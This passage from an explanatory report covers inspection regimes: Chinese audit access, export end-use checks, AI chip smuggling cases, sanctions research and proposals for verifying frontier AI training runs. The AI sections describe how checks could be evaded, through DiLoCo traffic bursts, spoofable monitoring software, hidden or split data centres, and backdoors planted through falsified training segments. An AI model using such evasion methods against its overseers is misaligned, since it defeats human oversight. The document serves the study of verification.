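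Access also led to larger penalties. In November 2023 the PCAOB imposed $7.9 million in fines on three China-based firms and four people. PwC's firms in Hong Kong and mainland China paid $7 million of this for failing to detect or prevent cheating on internal training tests. More than 1,000 people at the Hong Kong firm and hundreds at the mainland one had shared answers. The previous record for a China-based firm was $50,000, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions three Chinese firms, including PwC affiliates*. In September 2024 China's regulators fined PwC's mainland firm 441 million yuan, about $62 million, and suspended it for six months over its audits of the property developer Evergrande. A foreign regulator with full access may still have less power over a firm than the firm's home government.

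Cases could also take years. In July 2025, five years after the Luckin scandal, the PCAOB revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, over its work for Luckin and two other companies. The firm and its only partner agreed to a $75,000 fine, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

The threat of a trading ban remains. Congress shortened the period before a ban from three years to two in December 2022, and the PCAOB must reconsider China's conduct at least once a year. As of December 2025, the PCAOB had no finding of obstruction in effect against any country, according to its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*.

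American officials are less confident about the quality of the access. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). It was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board, and the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards there (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026). A chairman's visit helps maintain relations, but inspectors would learn more about gaming by comparing the audit papers with evidence from outside the audit firm, such as bank records.

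### Whether inspection improved the audits

PCAOB inspections abroad help avoid the selection problem, because governments rather than audit firms decided which firms could avoid inspection. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection exposure improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies in countries that admitted the inspectors with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Lamoreaux found no such differences before the inspections began.

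That last result makes it less likely that the inspected auditors were already better before inspections began. But the countries that refused may have differed in other ways that began to matter only later. Lamoreaux's measures are also indirect, since an auditor who fears an inspection may issue more warnings out of caution, even when the client is sound.

Shroff (2020) found in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* that companies whose auditors came under PCAOB oversight raised more outside money and invested more than comparable companies. This fits the idea that investors trust accounts more when somebody checks the auditor. Fundraising and investment are also more direct measures of outcomes than a count of warnings.

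Neither study measured the effect of the 2022 agreement with China. Their findings give reason to expect better Chinese audits, but the conditions they studied differ from China's. China granted access only after a threat to its companies' share listings, and some of the companies it controlled had already chosen to leave. A fair test would compare audits of Chinese companies that stayed in New York, before and after 2022, with audits by the same firms for companies listed only in China. Falling deficiency rates alone would be weaker evidence, because audit firms learn what inspectors look for, and inspectors may move on to different audits.

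### End-use checks and the 60-day clock

The United States applies similar pressure to foreign buyers of its technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive goods. Its officers at American embassies make end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as stated. An officer may visit a buyer before BIS grants an export licence, or afterwards to look for the item. The officers have no police powers abroad and need the host government's consent. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and sends its own officials along.

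In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set deadlines for checks on foreign buyers. If a host government's inaction blocks a check for 60 days, BIS begins to add the buyer to its Unverified List, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022). Suppliers then lose licence exemptions for that buyer and must get a written statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts moving the buyer to the Entity List, where suppliers need a licence that BIS often refuses. The rule in the Federal Register (2022) made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a possible ground for adding a buyer to the Entity List.

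On the day it announced the policy, BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List and removed nine, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. For parties already on the list, the second countdown also started that day and ended in early December. Later that month, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*, BIS removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after verifying that they were genuine, and added dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List.

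The 27 removals are the best sign that the policy worked, because BIS verified buyers that it had previously been unable to check. The additions to the Entity List are harder to interpret. Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's largest maker of a common type of memory chip, was added to the Unverified List in October and the Entity List in December. But BIS's main reason for the second listing was the risk that the company would supply other restricted Chinese firms, so the company might have faced the same penalty even if no check had been blocked.

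The policy can punish a company that would gladly admit an inspector. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* pointed out that restrictions escalate whether the company or its government prevented the check. This is deliberate, since a company losing its suppliers has a reason to lobby its government to allow checks. But because the government may have prevented the check, being on the Unverified List is weak evidence of a company's wrongdoing.

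The threat loses force when the United States wants something else from the host government. In June 2026, during a US-China trade truce, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had delayed adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *Trump's China Visit Will Likely Extend Trade Truce*. If a government thinks there is a 50% chance that BIS will impose a penalty, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same effect as a certain one. In the earlier inspection-game example, it would have to exceed 4 instead of 2 before a cheat accepted the stronger inspection.

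### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

American prosecutors have described how smugglers of AI chips deceived inspectors in countries that did not block checks. Many of the chips went first to Malaysia or Singapore, where exporters could send them without a licence, and then to China, where exporters needed one. American officers could visit the buyers in Malaysia and Singapore, but there were few officers. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, noted that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

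The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. Prosecutors allege that two of its managers and a contractor had a Southeast Asian company order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China, according to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men's alleged conduct broke its rules.

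In August 2025 Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the team was looking at non-working dummy units because the real servers had already gone to China. A recording from that December allegedly captured the contractor, Willy Sun, and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), which drew on the court papers.

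More visits of the same kind would have achieved little, because the inspectors would have read the same false stickers again. Switching on a few machines would have been much harder to defeat. If half of the 2,107 servers were dummies, the chance that ten picked at random were all real would be less than one in a thousand. The inspectors would have needed electricity, time and the right to choose which machines to test. The buyer could have refused any of these, but the inspectors would have learned something from a refusal.

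Investigators obtained evidence that a site visit could not have provided. In a separate case, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a California computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), they cite bank records, a packing list showing 27 servers bound for Kuala Lumpur, and an email in which an associate told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Lui could face more than 20 years in prison if convicted on every charge, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

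By December 2026 the Justice Department had charged 14 people in five such cases, in one of which a court excluded key evidence. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November and agreed to give evidence if asked. Wally Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty. The third defendant, Steven Chang, lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Taiwan's own prosecutors have been able to act there. In August 2026 they indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 advanced Nvidia servers had entered China, according to EconoTimes. American prosecutors need a local partner like this when suspects live abroad, and China is unlikely to be one.

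The prosecutions may cover only a small part of the trade. Lui's 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, the $810 million of hardware in his case and Super Micro's would come to about 2,900 servers, or some 23,000 chips at eight per server. Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate was that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024 alone, but their plausible range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, so the share of smugglers prosecutors have caught is uncertain.

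Prosecution is also slow. Lui's alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024, and agents arrested him in October 2026. A conviction would not bring the servers back, although Nvidia says it will not repair or support smuggled equipment. An end-use check can in principle reveal a missing server within weeks, while officials can still stop the next shipment. Prosecutions and end-use checks can reinforce each other. A buyer who stages a warehouse for an inspector creates evidence of intent, and a defendant who pleads guilty can explain to inspectors how the staging worked.

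American policy has meanwhile changed the incentive to smuggle chips. In 2025 the Trump administration began allowing less powerful Nvidia chips into China in return for 15% of the revenue. By January 2026 it had approved sales of the stronger H200, but Chinese officials told customs agents not to let that chip in, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in Shanghai amid China regulatory headwinds*. Legal sales of a chip should make smuggling it less profitable, but they do not help with chips that remain banned.

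The Commerce Department also moved to close the main smuggling route. In November 2026 it announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. BIS can then examine buyers before any chips ship, but it will still need officers to visit them, and smugglers could move to another country.

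### Xinjiang and the presumption of guilt

Congress gave up on verifying conditions on site for goods from Xinjiang, a region of western China. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang comes from forced labour, and bans its import. The same presumption applies to goods from companies on a government list. An importer can overturn the presumption only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding legal standard. An importer can also avoid it by showing that the goods have no connection to Xinjiang or a listed company.

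Under ordinary rules, customs officers would need evidence against a particular factory, but nobody could collect it freely in Xinjiang. Several international auditing companies said in 2020 that they would no longer do labour audits there. The state may punish workers who speak to auditors, so even a factory visit with private interviews could produce a false result.

Under the presumption, an exporter gains nothing by keeping inspectors out. But the presumption also penalises honest producers, who may be unable to prove their innocence for the same reason that investigators cannot prove anyone's guilt. Congress in effect decided that it was better to block clean goods than to admit goods made with forced labour. An inspectorate makes the same choice when it treats every refusal of access as a violation.

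Customs officers can partly enforce the ban without access to China. They examine purchase records along the supply chain, and isotope tests can indicate where the cotton in a shirt grew because the fibre, like the dust at the Kalaye workshop, retains physical evidence that changing the paperwork cannot remove.

But the law's success at the border is weak evidence about conditions in Xinjiang. A manufacturer can use materials from elsewhere for American orders and sell products made with Xinjiang materials to other countries. Fewer American imports would then involve forced labor, while the same people worked under the same coercion. Establishing how often this happens would require independent access, which China has not granted despite the presumption.

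### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in only 34% of about 200 episodes since the First World War. The success rate was about 50% when the goal was a modest change in policy, and lower when the goal was more ambitious. Letting an inspector see some audit papers is a modest demand compared with giving up a weapons programme.

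Even the 34% success rate may be too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of the same study and accepted only five. He argued that force had settled the dispute in 18 of the others. It is also hard to separate the effect of sanctions from that of military pressure in Iraq, where sanctions and the threat of invasion operated together.

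Both counts depend on which cases enter the data. Governments that give in to a threat are never sanctioned, so a list of imposed sanctions covers mainly governments that were willing to endure them. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that this has hidden much of the effect of sanctions in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. American laws of the late 1970s made the threat to cut off aid and trade to states seeking such weapons much more credible. If leaders took the threat seriously, the states that depended most on the United States should have stopped starting weapons programmes, leaving only those with little to lose.

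Miller found this pattern in data on nuclear programmes from 1950 to 2000. After the change, states that relied heavily on the United States were much less likely to start seeking a bomb. Sanctions mostly failed against programmes already under way, because the states still pursuing them were prepared to endure the sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan, which had begun their programmes before the threat was so clear, gave way to American pressure. Iran and North Korea had few remaining ties to the United States to lose.

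Cases where the threat of sanctions worked are hard to identify, because a state without a weapons programme may have feared sanctions or may simply not have wanted a bomb. To address this, Miller compared states more and less dependent on the United States before and after the threat became credible, which is much better than counting every non-nuclear state as a success. But states that depend on the United States often also have its military protection, and most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same decades. Few states have ever sought nuclear weapons, so the statistics cannot fully separate the effect of threatened sanctions from these other influences.

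A list of imposed sanctions can easily miss threats that succeeded. It would leave out the agreement over Chinese audits, for example, because the United States has never imposed a trading ban under the 2020 law. The best evidence that the threat of a ban mattered is the long record of refusal before it, which most cases of successful deterrence lack.

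## How could inspectors check a frontier AI training run?

An end-use check can confirm that a server is where its buyer said it would be, but enforcing a limit on AI training would also require inspectors to find out what the server has been computing. Regulators currently rely on what developers report. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures developers reported.

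No treaty limits AI training runs. Most proposals for inspecting them assume a future agreement, usually between the United States and China.

### What inspectors would need to establish

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three claims a government might want to check: that the chips are where their owner says they are, that known chips have not carried out a run above an agreed compute limit, and that a developer ran the required safety tests on the right model rather than a weaker one.

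Evidence that supports one claim about a training run may do little to support others. A correct chip count does not show what the chips were doing, and an accurate record of one run does not rule out another run elsewhere. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore separate checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing, which could be hosted in a known data centre or a hidden one. They also point out that confirming a run stayed under a limit does not show that the limit improves safety.

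### How quickly a run can finish

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose the run achieves 40% of the theoretical maximum (its utilisation). The data centre then performs

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

At that rate, a run reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 289 days. An inspector who came on the same date every year could miss even the larger run, because it could start after one visit and finish before the next. A surprise visit on a random day would have about an 8% chance of catching the smaller run in progress, and 12 such visits would have about a 63% chance.

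Even an inspector who arrives during a training run might not recognise it, because chips training a model look the same as chips running a finished model to answer users (inference). Inspectors therefore need records that cover the time between visits and that the developer cannot rewrite.

Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues, propose "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify it, and the two sides work out whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a violation. In the example, the chips could perform about 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of that capacity, or more than 99.2% if the data centre had 100,000 chips. A large data centre needs much more complete records because a forbidden run takes up a smaller share of its chip time.

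The calculation also depends on utilisation. A developer that secretly achieved 50% utilisation could finish the smaller run in 23 days, with less unexplained chip time. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an unsolved problem.

### Counting chips and reading the logs

Inspectors could begin by comparing a list of serial numbers with purchase records and the chips in the racks. Scher and Thiergart think this could start almost immediately, with cameras to show whether chips leave afterwards. Because stickers were allegedly swapped in the Super Micro case, inspectors should also run a calculation on a random sample of machines. If 500 chips were missing, inspectors would need repair, resale and disposal records to find out whether the chips had broken or gone to another site.

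The inspectors would then look for tampering. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes continuously monitoring who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and randomly inspecting the monitoring equipment and any seals. Inspectors can see whether a cable is in the right socket, but they can't tell by looking at a chip whether someone has altered its circuits, so the design never asks either side to trust a chip that the other side made.

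Power logs give a rough upper limit on how much computing took place. But as Ansari notes, they cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Programs that also use network and chip data have identified training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, although nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to disguise a run.

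Network traffic may be more revealing. In a large training run, many copies of a model process different data and must regularly share their gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust the weights. Copies that are answering users don't need to do this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, would need to exchange about 1.3 terabytes of gradients at each training step. At one megabyte per second, that would take more than 15 days. Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips could therefore make large-scale training impractical while leaving enough capacity to answer users.

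Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two computers with two chips each. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the computers, while answering text queries produced about 10 kilobytes. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes, closer to their limit of one megabyte.

They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a method in which each computer trains alone and shares its progress only occasionally, here every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still at least 150 times the limit. At DeepSeek-R1's scale, with ten-second steps, a developer using this method under the limit would wait about 15 days after every 83 minutes of training, unless it could compress the data.

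This is good evidence that the two activities look different on a small, honest system, but much weaker evidence about a party that cheats, because the monitoring software ran on the inspected party's own computers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable". They also did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference and could produce less distinctive traffic. The limit also would not stop a smaller run that fitted within one group of chips.

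### Sampling checkpoints and repeating the work

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* is the best-known treatment of how to check a training run from saved copies of its weights. Shavit proposed that software built into each chip would occasionally record the weights held in the chip's memory, in a form that inspectors could retrieve. The developer would keep enough information to show which training run had produced those weights. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and governments would track chip sales to stop anyone from building a large cluster outside the inspection system.

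In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) credits Shavit with a simpler check, in which randomly chosen chips receive a cryptographic challenge. If a chip answers late, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so a late answer would be a reason to investigate but would not prove a violation.

Later proposals rely on hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Changing the file even slightly produces a different hash, but the hash does not reveal the file's contents. A developer could therefore give inspectors a hash of each checkpoint during the run and keep the weights secret. If it later substituted a different checkpoint, the hashes would not match.

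To check the record, the inspectors choose a point in the run at random. The developer supplies the checkpoint before that point, the code, and the exact training data used next. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Even an honest developer may fail this test, because computers round numbers as they add them. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different weights, and therefore different hashes. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this for a model with 1.6 billion weights by fixing the order of the operations, which made training somewhat slower. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat any step exactly, even on different types of hardware.

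*ReplayAudit* (2026) extends exact replay to larger models, but only for fine-tuning an existing model, not for training one from scratch. The researchers repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and all of them matched the original run. They also showed that the record has to identify the starting model, because a dishonest contractor could otherwise swap the model without detection. Frontier models are much larger, and exact replay across tens of thousands of chips may be slower or less reliable.

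Random replays are good at exposing a largely invented record. If 1% of a run's segments are false, 300 replays will find at least one about 95% of the time. But if only one segment in 10,000 is false, they will find it just 3% of the time. Such a small falsification matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They want many volunteers to share the work of checking every step, which is possible for a public model but not for a secret one.

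Replays also need a trusted computer large enough to be useful. In the earlier example, 100 trusted chips working at the same efficiency would take 29 days to repeat 1% of the smaller run. A successful replay shows only that the declared run happened as recorded. The developer could have trained another model on the same chips in the remaining time, so inspectors would still need the compute accounts.

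### Testing the right model

A developer that has kept to the compute limit could still submit a weaker model for its safety tests. Inspectors could compare the hash of the tested model with the hashes of the final checkpoint and the copy that users receive. If the developer trains the model further after the tests, the hashes will no longer match, and the parties will have to decide whether the change requires new tests.

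The software around a model also affects what it can do, for example by letting it search the web or run code. Cankaya therefore proposes that developers submit hashes of that software along with the checkpoints.

Some AI chips have a secure area that can run agreed code while hiding the data from both sides. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to test a model without revealing the weights to the inspectors or the test questions to the developer. They warn that current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Identifying the model also doesn't make the tests any better. MIRI's *Summary* of their report says that, as of 2026, AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. (The next section covers what evaluators have seen inside AI companies.)

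### What researchers have built so far

Two companies were working on more realistic trials in the summer of 2026. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo described its pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices called network taps copy the data that the chips receive and send over cables, so that another computer can repeat the work. Amodo also described a test site at Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks on racks of H100 servers. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

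Lucid's arrangement could produce better evidence than most demonstrations because the people who build the checks do not choose how they are attacked. But Amodo reported no results from either project, and both companies have an interest in presenting the field as promising.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would place the monitoring at the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of at every chip, which leaves far fewer devices to install and guard. The design provides evidence about what a known cluster did, but it does not address chips that inspectors don't know about.

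| Check | Tested by late 2026 | Still untested or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Telling training from inference by traffic | Four chips and one evasion method | A frontier cluster whose owner falsifies the data |
| Repeating training steps exactly | Models of up to 14 billion weights | A frontier run |
| Network taps and repeated computation | Pilot on one rack under way | Use between rival states |
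| Measuring compute inside the chip | Ordinary performance counters exist | A version that resists tampering |
| Counting chips on site | Similar counts in export control | Regular counts under an AI treaty |

The performance counters in Nvidia's H100 chips can already track FLOP and power use. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering but also the easiest to manipulate, because they were designed for debugging software.

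### Chips that inspectors do not know about

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Belfield explains that this might work because many steps in making advanced AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies. By contrast, the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

A registry would work best for chips made after it began. Inspectors would have to reconstruct where earlier chips went, and smugglers have already moved many of them. Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. With that many chips like those in the example, a developer would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks.

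Governments could also look for the data centres. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest satellite images, heat, electricity use, customs records and large payments as evidence. They also explain that a state might hide a data centre by building it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, putting it inside a power plant, or buying equipment through shell companies.

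These methods are most likely to find the largest sites. Belfield projected that a frontier run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, which would be hard to hide. But a site with the 10,000 chips in the example would need only 14 megawatts if each chip and its supporting equipment drew 1.4 kilowatts, and many factories could plausibly use that much.

A developer might not need a large hidden site to cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a developer that works out a forbidden method in a small secret data centre, then uses it for a large run in a monitored one. The proposed answer is to have inspectors check all the code used in large monitored runs for the forbidden method, but this would show them some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

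Distributed training creates a similar problem. If a treaty exempted data centres with fewer than 1,000 chips, a state could spread 10,000 chips over 20 exempt sites. Communication between the sites would slow the run, but methods such as DiLoCo reduce that delay. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites, and that strict limits on outside connections could stop those sites from working together. Chipmakers could also make chips that can do only inference. MIRI notes that some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but thinks a determined state might still be able to train models on them.

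### Keeping inspectors from taking the model

An inspector with enough access to check a training run could also copy the model's weights, so inspection involves the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. Inspection therefore needs a form of managed access in which automated tools carry out most of the checks.

In Cankaya's design, network taps record the traffic but send the inspectors only hashes, while the developer keeps the original data on site. When the inspectors ask for a random sample, it goes into a secure computing environment with no outside network connection. Computers there repeat the work and release only an agreed answer, such as whether the model was on the approved list. Each side checks the other's equipment, and the inspection team includes people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

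Cryptography might eventually replace some of these precautions. Lawfare describes methods that let one party run a program on private data and prove that the result is correct without showing anyone the data. Cankaya regards such proofs as an option once they mature.

Cankaya also sets demanding practical targets that he or she hopes engineers can meet. The system should fit existing hardware within weeks or months and cost less than 10% as much as the equipment it monitors, ideally less than 1%. In the working paper, Cankaya asks outside experts to find mistakes in the design.

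### How far the main proposals rely on access

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by how much cooperation they need. Governments could use five without access to the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The remaining two, location tracking and automatic reporting by chips, need rules for hardware makers.

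If a state refused inspectors, the remaining evidence would mostly be about buildings, equipment and money, plus whatever insiders were willing to reveal. Wasil and colleagues also think data centre inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden run. In the earlier example, those logs would let an annual visitor find a run that had already ended.

Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, if chips cannot securely report their own location, inspectors can count them and install cameras. But such inspections are more intrusive, so a state that fears espionage may refuse them and prefer to wait for better hardware.

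Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. The three technical layers are security features in chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

Suppose each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation. If all six layers were independent, at least one would expose it about 88% of the time. If a single flaw made the three technical layers succeed or fail together, the figure would fall to about 76%. Both figures are well above the 20% needed for deterrence in the earlier inspection game, so even imperfect layers could be useful. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The other three layers could start sooner, although their success would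 depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal those people were.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In their Oxford Martin School report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, they conclude that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes would use special-purpose monitoring hardware and a new data centre that both sides had verified, where computers could check private data without revealing it. They expect rules for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, to be much harder to verify.

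Harack and colleagues assume that governments will pay for equipment that does not yet exist at the necessary scale, so their optimism conflicts less with the other reports than it first appears to. The reports' agreement that verification is feasible is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate studies would be, because Scher worked on the Oxford report as well as his own, and Miles Brundage worked on the Oxford report and the six-layer one. Scher and Cankaya work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of powerful AI and so has an interest in showing that governments could enforce one.

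### An international inspectorate

The inspectors could work for an International AI Agency, which Belfield proposes should grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. It would start by evaluating frontier models, then monitor compliance and try out data centre audits. A separate agreement would let only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips. This would penalise countries for refusing inspection, much as the threat of delisting did for Chinese companies, but would have less effect on a country that could make its own chips.

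Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who argue for automatic triggers, base their proposal on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In two-party treaties, states inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with many parties, institutions supplied the inspectors in about 47% of cases. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as state inspectors did. These figures describe what negotiators chose, but do not show which choices caught more violations.

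The proposed agency would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports, cloud use, and data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit when something unusual appeared or a member state asked, and would also make routine visits to the most important sites.

False alarms could overwhelm a system for monitoring data centres. Suppose it monitors 1,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules, and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Inspectors would have to visit about 50 innocent sites as well as the guilty one. If this happened every month, they would make about 600 unnecessary visits a year. Raising the threshold for flagging a site would reduce false alarms but miss more violations.

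Engineers can estimate these error rates, but governments must decide which to accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls that the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would tolerate. The talks produced no comprehensive ban, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

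An AI inspectorate would also have to investigate alarms without assuming guilt. Cankaya notes that a hash might fail to match because of a hardware fault, a software mistake or an attempt to cheat. Inspectors who excuse every mismatch as a fault will do little to deter cheating, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for common errors and agree beforehand on what the developer must reveal at each stage of an investigation.

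Some proposals would keep inspectors on site. An article in a draft treaty on *Research Restriction Verification* would place auditors from a new international agency inside selected high-risk organisations, including former AI research organisations. These auditors could notice changes in a team's work more easily than visiting inspectors, but they could also grow too close to their hosts, as bank supervisors sometimes have.

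### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Almost all of these proposals borrow from nuclear or chemical inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify several problems with this. A nerve agent such as sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or one that helps with cyberattacks. Inspectors would therefore have to identify what was present and also judge what a model could do. AI capabilities also change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision.

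Recruiting inspectors would be harder too. By one estimate, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that cannot match industry salaries might have to borrow staff from the companies it inspects, or train people who soon leave to join them.

AI inspectors also depend much more than nuclear inspectors on evidence secured during the training run. Uranium particles at the Kalaye workshop survived months of alterations, but a developer can quickly delete a checkpoint or move a copy abroad.

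*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests that states are less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI because they give its risks a lower priority, though this could change. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request shows interest from companies, but not that a state would agree to admit foreign inspectors.

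Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, argues that people often reject the comparison with the IAEA in terms that are too general. She examined 24 of the agency's tools separately. A public database of news, research papers and shipping information about AI seemed highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers seemed moderately feasible. A full inventory of a data centre's hardware, the first step of the inspection described above, seemed much less feasible, because no international body has the power to demand one.

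The time available may be another reason to prefer the more modest tools. Ansari cites an estimate that security and metering features built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to spread widely enough. Governments can require such features most easily while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than the work would take.

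## How much have evaluators been allowed to see inside AI companies?

In 2026, while researchers were testing ways to verify a future treaty, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside evaluators into their offices. The evaluators saw far more than they could from outside, but each company chose its evaluators and negotiated the limits with them. By December, OpenAI and one of its evaluators were arguing in public about how much access the company had promised.

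### Testing a finished model from outside

Evaluators have mostly tested new models through an API, an interface for sending a model requests and receiving its answers. METR had unusually good access of this kind for its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR, OpenAI provided both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and told METR about incidents inside the company.

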